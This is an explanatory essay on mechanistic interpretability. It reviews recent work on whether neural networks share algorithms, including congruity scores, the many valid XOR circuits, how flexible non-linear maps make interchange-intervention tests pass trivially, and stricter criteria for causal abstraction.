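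Researchers turned each of six methods into a transformer, then trained 100 networks of different sizes to follow each one, for a total of 600. Every network was more than 96% accurate, so comparing scores would have revealed almost nothing. Congruity was high between networks that used the same method. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting methods, and 0.01 between the sorting methods and the two that look for duplicates. A congruity of 0.01 means that a network's own variants were closer to it than networks from the other group about 99.5% of the time.

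This is the best evidence for the test, because Sun and Toneva knew the right answer in advance. The middle figure also suggests that congruity can reflect partial similarity. But if the 0.43 includes comparisons of each sorting method with itself, the average between different methods would be only about 0.24.

In this experiment, all 100 networks for a method came from the same original transformer and were trained to copy its intermediate steps, which might be why they resemble one another. The result would be more convincing if congruity were also high between networks that had learned the same method independently.

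The comparison of real language models has a similar problem. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model and used 200 sentences from a task in which the model must choose the right name. Average congruity was 0.13 between the GPT-2 and Pythia families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. But the models in a family also learned from the same text and have similar designs, which could make their representations similar even if their algorithms differ. A fairer test would include two models from one family that use different algorithms, or two models from different families known to share an algorithm.

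It is also unclear what counts as a high score. Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token in ordinary text with how it labels words by part of speech, and found a congruity of 0.48. That is higher than the average among the sorting methods, even though predicting tokens and labeling words are quite different tasks.

Sun and Toneva also prove that similar representations limit how different two algorithms can be. In simplified form,

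distance between algorithms ≤ spread of the first + spread of the second + distance between representations + error terms.

The spread of an algorithm is the greatest difference between two networks that implement it. If those networks can differ widely, the limit tells us little. Researchers also choose a level of description, without stating it, when they choose which changes to make to produce the variants. A high score doesn't show which algorithm the models share.

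### Several algorithms can fit one network

All these tests assume that there is a fact about which algorithm a network uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual standards for an explanation pick out just one. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build it from simpler operations, including:

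- (a or b) and not (a and b)
- (a and not b) or (b and not a)

The two versions always give the same output but have different intermediate values. If both inputs are 1, both expressions in brackets are true in the first version and false in the second.

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, so Méloux and colleagues could check every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations as a sequence of logical operations. They then tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions. Both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to parts of the network.

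XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little noise the researchers added, so a wrong algorithm has few chances to fail. Harder tasks might leave fewer candidates, and the number of explanations did fall as the researchers trained networks to compute more logical functions at once, up to four. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody has been able to make a complete count in a language model.

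Because networks that use other algorithms can also pass the test, two passes are weaker evidence of a shared algorithm. If half of those other networks would pass, a network that uses the algorithm is only twice as likely to pass as one that doesn't. Researchers who report that two networks fit the same algorithm should also report which rival algorithms they tried and whether those fit too.

### When the map does the work

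Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a more general objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Researchers use a map to convert a network's activity into the algorithm's intermediate values. The paper proves that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm fits any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activity in every layer and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activity that leads to it.

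Such a map can work roughly like a lookup table. Each input produces its own pattern of activity, so the map can label that pattern with the intermediate values the algorithm would compute for that input. When a swap calls for a new combination of values, the map can supply a pattern that leads to the required answer. The network then passes every test, but only because the map contains the algorithm.

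Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models on choosing the right name and showed that a flexible map can make a model appear to use an algorithm it doesn't. The candidate algorithm first works out whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, then picks the right one. With a flexible map, interchange intervention accuracy was 100% even for models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. So if two trained models both pass with such a map, that is no evidence that they share the algorithm.

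### Making the tests harder to pass

The simplest remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps did not fit the untrained models. In the Pythia model with 410 million weights, the fit improved roughly as the model learned the task and was nearly perfect only at the end of training. We would expect this if linear maps detect something the model has learned. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that researchers knew of no large pretrained language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks sometimes do.

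Linear maps are not a complete solution, because they sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also combine unrelated features into something that looks like the variable researchers are looking for. Suppose, for example, that a network has two neurons. One adds the three numbers a, b and c in a single step, and it alone determines the output. The other holds a + b − c and isn't connected to the output.

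| | Neuron 1 (a + b + c) | Neuron 2 (a + b − c) | Average of the two | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 2, 3) | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Input (2, 5, 9) | 16 | −2 | 7 | 9 |
| First input after the swap | 10 | 4 | 7 | 3 |

The average of the two neurons is always a + b, and half their difference is c. If we swap the average and leave the difference alone, the network returns 10, as (a + b) + c predicts. The prediction holds for every pair of inputs, so the algorithm passes the test, even though the network never uses a + b to reach its answer. Changing only the second neuron would reveal this, because the output would stay the same.

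More flexible maps make such accidents more likely. In one test, *Parasite Features* used a flexible map and found a pathway through which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether its verb was singular or plural. But the simplest maps can miss variables that a network does use, so researchers can't avoid errors just by choosing the simplest one.

Researchers can also test a map on inputs they didn't use to find it. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible map on sentences with new names, its accuracy was low, which showed that it was closer to a lookup table than an explanation of how the model works. Another check is to repeat the search on an untrained network and on one known to use a different algorithm. If these networks pass as easily as the two in question, the result is weak evidence of a shared algorithm.

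In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (2024), Palumbo and colleagues propose axioms that require a valid explanation to match the network part by part, as well as in its final output. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't show where a network represents each variable. One stricter definition therefore gives each variable a separate block of the network. If the blocks have to be whole neurons, this rules out the false match in the two-neuron network, since neither neuron holds a + b. But it would also rule out any real variable that a network spreads over neurons it uses for other things.

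Conditions like these remove some false matches but can still leave more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues found hundreds of interpretations for each XOR circuit, even though each interpretation had to be consistent at every neuron. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't narrow these to a single explanation either. They suggest looking for explanations that meet several standards at once, including accounting for why the parts left out don't matter.

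For some purposes, an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Suppose that swapping a + b changes two networks' answers in the same way for every pair of inputs tested, including pairs not used to find the map. A researcher can then use one network to predict how the other will respond to that swap, even if a second algorithm would fit both networks equally well.
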